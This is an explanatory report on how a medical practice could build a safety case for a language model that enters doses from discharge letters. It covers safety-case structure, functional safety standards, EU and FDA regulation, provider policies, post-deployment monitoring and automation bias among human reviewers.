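Suppose the practice has run its prompt on 7,500 letters without a dangerous error, and its pharmacist has caught all 59 planted ones. These results support the target of one dangerous wrong dose in 50,000 letters only if certain assumptions hold, such as that next year's letters will resemble those in the test. In aviation, rail and nuclear power, engineers set out such assumptions in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

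### A safety case for the medication record

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is something like a test result, and an argument gives the reason why the evidence supports the claim. The practice's main claim could be:

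> With this prompt, this model version and a pharmacist's check, fewer than 1 in 50,000 discharge letters result in a dangerous wrong dose in the database.

The claim holds only under stated operating conditions. In this example, the letters are typed, come from the local hospital and concern adults, and the software sends the model one letter at a time. Staff enter everything else by hand. The hazards are errors that could injure a patient, such as an old dose, a wrong unit, a missing medicine or a one-week dose with no end date.

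The argument then has five steps:

| Step | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model enters a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 2,500 letters | 7,500 letters without such an error | Mistakes in the reference records |
| The pharmacist misses fewer than 1 in 20 of these errors | 59 of 59 planted errors caught | A pharmacist who knew the test was under way |
| The overall rate is the product of the two | Planted errors that imitate the model's own | Letters that mislead both the model and the pharmacist |
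| Future letters resemble the test letters | A monthly count of each kind of letter | A new clinic or letter template |
| The system stays the same | A saved prompt and model name | A change on the provider's side |

The third step is the weakest. If the pharmacist misses half of the model's real errors instead of 1 in 20, a dangerous dose reaches the database in 1 of 5,000 letters, ten times the target rate. The test on 7,500 letters can't detect this because it measures only the model's performance.

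### How a published template treats prompts and updates

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and built a reusable template for AI safety cases. They treat the prompt as part of the system. A model's behaviour depends heavily on its prompt, the documents and tools it has, and how people use it, so nobody can assess its safety without considering these factors.

Updates are harder to handle for language models than for aircraft software, which stays frozen after certification. A model's supplier can change it without its customers' agreement. Lee and colleagues therefore want each safety case to be versioned, with new evidence whenever the system changes. They include reproducibility, coverage and recency in their criteria for good evidence, but don't specify a number of runs or prompt rewordings.

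Some of the sample arguments from Lee and colleagues show how a safety case can look complete and still be weak. In one, an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score of 0.18 is below a threshold of 0.25. If that score were a failure rate from 50 tests, the 95% interval would reach about 0.31, above the threshold. In another, a new version of a language model counts as safe because it matches its predecessors on safety benchmarks and they caused no trouble for a year. The GPT-4o update that made easily skimmed text 48% less likely casts doubt on such reasoning. The samples only illustrate types of logic, and Lee and colleagues warn that past test results can't guarantee future behaviour.

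The template also allows an argument from compliance, in which a system is acceptable because it follows a recognised framework. The practice could use this argument only if such a framework included the right questions about its prompt.

### What the functional safety standards cover

Most established standards for safety functions don't cover AI, and some forbid it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a first attempt to fill this gap, but as a technical report it gives advice rather than requirements. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reprints it in full.

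TR 5469 sorts uses of AI in two ways. The first is by class:

- **Class I:** existing safety standards are sufficient.
- **Class II:** developers need additional methods as well.
- **Class III:** no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

Deep learning models, including language models, are more likely to fall into Class II or III. The second way to classify AI is by usage level, from A1, where AI can make decisions inside a safety function, to D, where engineers have isolated the AI so that it can't affect safety.

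Level C, which covers AI that affects a safety function from outside, fits the medication record most closely. One example in TR 5469 is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. In the practice, the pharmacist and the dose checks are the safety system, and each wrong dose is another error they have to catch. If the model is Class III, however, TR 5469 provides a route only at Level D, which the practice can't use because the model's output goes into the patient's record.

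TR 5469's advice on testing contains nothing specific to prompts. Its most relevant question is whether results stay stable across inputs that a person would group together. Two differently phrased letters listing the same medicines would qualify, and a tester could reasonably extend the idea to two wordings of a prompt. TR 5469 is less useful on run-to-run variation. It describes AI outputs as seemingly random "although the algorithm itself is deterministic", which isn't true of a commercial service that draws each token at random.

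A successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will go further. Part 1 will set requirements for AI inside safety functions and for conventional safety functions that protect against AI, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The series was unfinished when comments on a committee draft of Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed on 11 April 2026. Even a finished specification is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

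ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, connects AI to ISO 26262, the established standard for the safety of vehicle electronics. It is also voluntary, and it doesn't apply to uses outside road vehicles, such as medical records.

### European law: consistent performance, from 2027 or 2028

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them in July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. The law firm Osborne Clarke describes a separate European Commission proposal under which these duties would no longer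 apply directly to medical devices.

The most relevant duty is in the European Commission's *Article 15*, which requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies, including those from its interaction with people. A backup plan is one permitted way to achieve this.

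Article 15 doesn't mention prompts or repeated runs. Its word "consistently" could mean that a system gives the same answer twice, or only that its accuracy doesn't decline over the years. Rewording a prompt might count as an inconsistency arising from interaction with people. The article also sets no numerical threshold, and under *Recital 74* the appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. A provider could apparently declare an average accuracy of 97% without disclosing whether the same 3% of letters always fail.

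The medication record might not be a high-risk system. It would be one if it legally counted as a medical device and needed outside assessment. A product can also be high-risk because it is a safety component, but the 2026 regulation narrows that definition to exclude tools meant only for efficiency or automation. The classification would therefore depend largely on what the seller says the product is for.

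The regulation also exempts most systems already in use when the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption doesn't make clear whether a new model version counts as a significant design change, although the new version could change a record more than a redesigned screen would.

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't apply directly to products in a separate part of the Act's list, such as drones. The EU instead puts AI requirements for aviation into aviation law, which the 2026 regulation also amended. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published a concept paper on machine learning in 2024, but it is guidance, not law.

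Conventional aviation rules allow much less variation. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US requirement that flight-critical software execute deterministically, which would rule out sampling tokens at random.

### The FDA's open questions

In the United States, a company that sold software such as the medication record would first have to settle whether it is a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the safety and effectiveness of devices, including software with a medical purpose. The FDA's guidance on how to meet the rules isn't binding. Carey's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* reports that in January 2026 the agency updated its guidance on which clinical decision support software falls outside the definition of a device.

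A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer update the AI in an approved device without a new application to the FDA. The plan describes the future changes and the tests they must pass, and the FDA must authorise it first. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, dates the current guidance to August 2025. Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* stresses that the manufacturer must carry out the changes exactly as planned. Such a plan suits a manufacturer that retrains its own model. A company that uses a supplier's language model can plan the tests for the next version, but it can't describe a change that the supplier hasn't announced.

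The FDA addressed such products in an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and proposes no policy change. The FDA asks 26 questions in it. One idea is to set expectations according to how independently a device acts and how serious the clinical consequences could be. The medication record software would rate low on independence if a pharmacist checked every entry, and much higher if it updated prescriptions by itself.

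The FDA's discussion paper identifies variation as a problem more openly than the AI Act does. The FDA's usual method is to test a representative sample of inputs and outputs, but it acknowledges that for generative AI "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for this (quoted in RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, 2026). Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach* (2026) adds that manufacturers may have to monitor both their own product and the underlying general-purpose model, because the same input can produce different outputs.

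More than 500 comments had arrived by the autumn, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two scales but warns that badly judged rules could delay patients' access to useful tools. Until the FDA turns any of these ideas into rules or guidance, manufacturers have no official figure for how often a device's answers may change.

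### What model providers require

Companies that supply language models also set conditions in their contracts. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 required a qualified professional to review medical advice before it reached the public. The rule covered consumer products, so it might not have applied to a medical practice that used the model internally. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 prohibited customers from automating high-stakes medical decisions without human review.

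Neither policy set an acceptable error rate or asked customers to test different prompt wordings or repeated runs. Both made customers responsible for checking the output, but a practice could comply by having a pharmacist approve every record, even if the pharmacist rarely noticed a mistake.

### After approval

The practice has to keep its evidence valid once the system is in use. It can do this by treating the prompt, schema, settings and model version as one numbered release. Any edit then creates a new release, which has to pass a regression test, meaning a rerun of the saved letters. Model providers eventually withdraw old versions, so the practice should test the replacement before the withdrawal date.

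Dangerous errors are too rare for their yearly count to show reliably that the error rate has risen. At 1 in 2,500 letters and 5,000 letters a year, the practice would expect two a year. If the rate doubled, it would expect four, but even at the original rate about one year in seven would have four or more by chance. Small corrections are common enough to reveal a change sooner. Suppose the pharmacist changes something in 5% of records, or about 20 of the 400 that arrive each month. The monthly count would usually vary between 11 and 29 by chance, so a jump to 40 would be obvious within a month.

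Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring both a system's input and its output. Input checks look for letters that differ from earlier ones, and output checks count corrections and cases the system passed to a person. They also recommend that the response grow with the severity of the problem, from more detailed logging to stopping the system.

When the system stops, a simpler backup has to take over. TR 5469 suggests one that uses no AI, which can be as basic as switching the equipment off. Switching off is safe for many machines, but at the practice it would leave Mrs K.'s previous prescription of 250 micrograms in the database. The backup should therefore mark her old doses as unconfirmed until someone has typed in the new ones. Staff also need to enter some letters by hand while the system is working, or they may be too out of practice to do it quickly when it fails.

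The last step is incident reporting. In the method that Pan and colleagues adapt from conventional engineering, staff record each failure, find its cause, correct it and check that the correction worked. If an old dose reached the database, the practice would add the letter it came from to its tests, along with similar letters that the model handled correctly. Pan and colleagues warn against calculating rates from incident reports alone. To interpret three wrong doses, the practice also needs to know whether they came from 300 letters or 30,000.

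### How well do people catch a model's mistakes?

Most of these safeguards end with a person checking the output. But people tend to accept a machine's suggestions too readily, which psychologists call automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays next to suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists graded 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%.

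A pharmacist who compares a record with a letter has an easier task, because the correct dose is usually there to read. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), an experiment closer to the practice's work, Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in a simulation. Students missed 38.3% fewer prescribing errors with correct computer warnings than with no warnings at all, but 33.3% more when the software should have warned them and didn't. The practice can expect the same trade-off from its own checks. A flag on a suspicious dose will help the pharmacist, but the pharmacist may check unflagged doses less carefully.

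People can also trust a model too little, as the doctors in the NOHARM study did when they left out good recommendations from GPT-5.4.

The most ordinary-looking errors are probably the hardest to catch. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician follows it, and no single part of the system appears to have failed. Mrs K.'s old digoxin dose could go unnoticed in the same way.

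A better model can make the pharmacist's job harder, because it is hard to stay alert for rare errors. At 20 letters a day and one dangerous error in 2,500 letters, the pharmacist would find a real one about every six months. Planting one error a week would keep the pharmacist in practice and, in a little over a year, produce the 59 results that the safety case needs. The software would have to remove each planted error before it reached the database.

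For a drug such as digoxin, the practice could also hide the model's answer until the pharmacist has read the letter and typed in the dose. The software would then compare the two doses. This removes the suggestion that causes automation bias, but it saves no time, so it makes sense only for the most dangerous drugs.

### Can anyone certify a general-purpose model?

Some experts doubt that general-purpose models can be certified at all. Certification traditionally compares a product with its specification, and a trained model has none. TR 5469 explains that the training data take the specification's place, so a tester can't trace a particular behaviour to a particular requirement. New data meant to fix one hazard can weaken protection against another. Lee and colleagues add that some abilities and risks become known only after training, so a certifier has no complete list of what to test.

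However, society already licenses people without a specification. Medical schools, for example, don't examine students on every possible patient. The FDA's discussion paper suggests a "competency assessment" modelled on physician training, in which a product would first be tested on benchmarks and then have to perform well in clinical use. The 2026 EU regulation also implies that outside bodies can assess products built on general-purpose models, because it gives such products their own category in the list that defines what each body may assess.

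The comparison with doctors has limits. A provider may replace a model after it passes an examination, whereas a doctor remains the same person. A popular model could also repeat the same mistake in thousands of practices, while a doctor's blind spot affects one group of patients. Finally, examiners have long experience of how students' answers relate to their later work, but much less experience with language models.

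The two sides share some ground, because even the more permissive proposals limit approval to a product for a stated use rather than a model for all uses. The FDA is considering a confidential file in which a developer could describe its model once for all the device makers that use the model. A lawyer quoted in Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026) compares this with a gel capsule maker revealing its ingredients to the FDA but not to the drug company. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing wouldn't authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to prove that its own product is safe.

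There is still disagreement over how much of the proof can rest on the model's measured performance and how much must come from the parts around it. TR 5469 says a system that can tolerate a failure is preferable to one that relies only on better AI. It describes a supervisor, a separate program that keeps the AI's output within safe limits. A certifier can examine the supervisor by conventional methods without understanding the model.

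This works well when a simple rule can recognise a dangerous output. For Mrs K.'s digoxin, a maximum dose limit would block 125 mg but not 250 micrograms. TR 5469 warns that stricter limits can restrict the AI so much that it adds no benefit. A rule that could always tell her current dose from her old one would have to interpret the letter, which is the task the practice gave the model.
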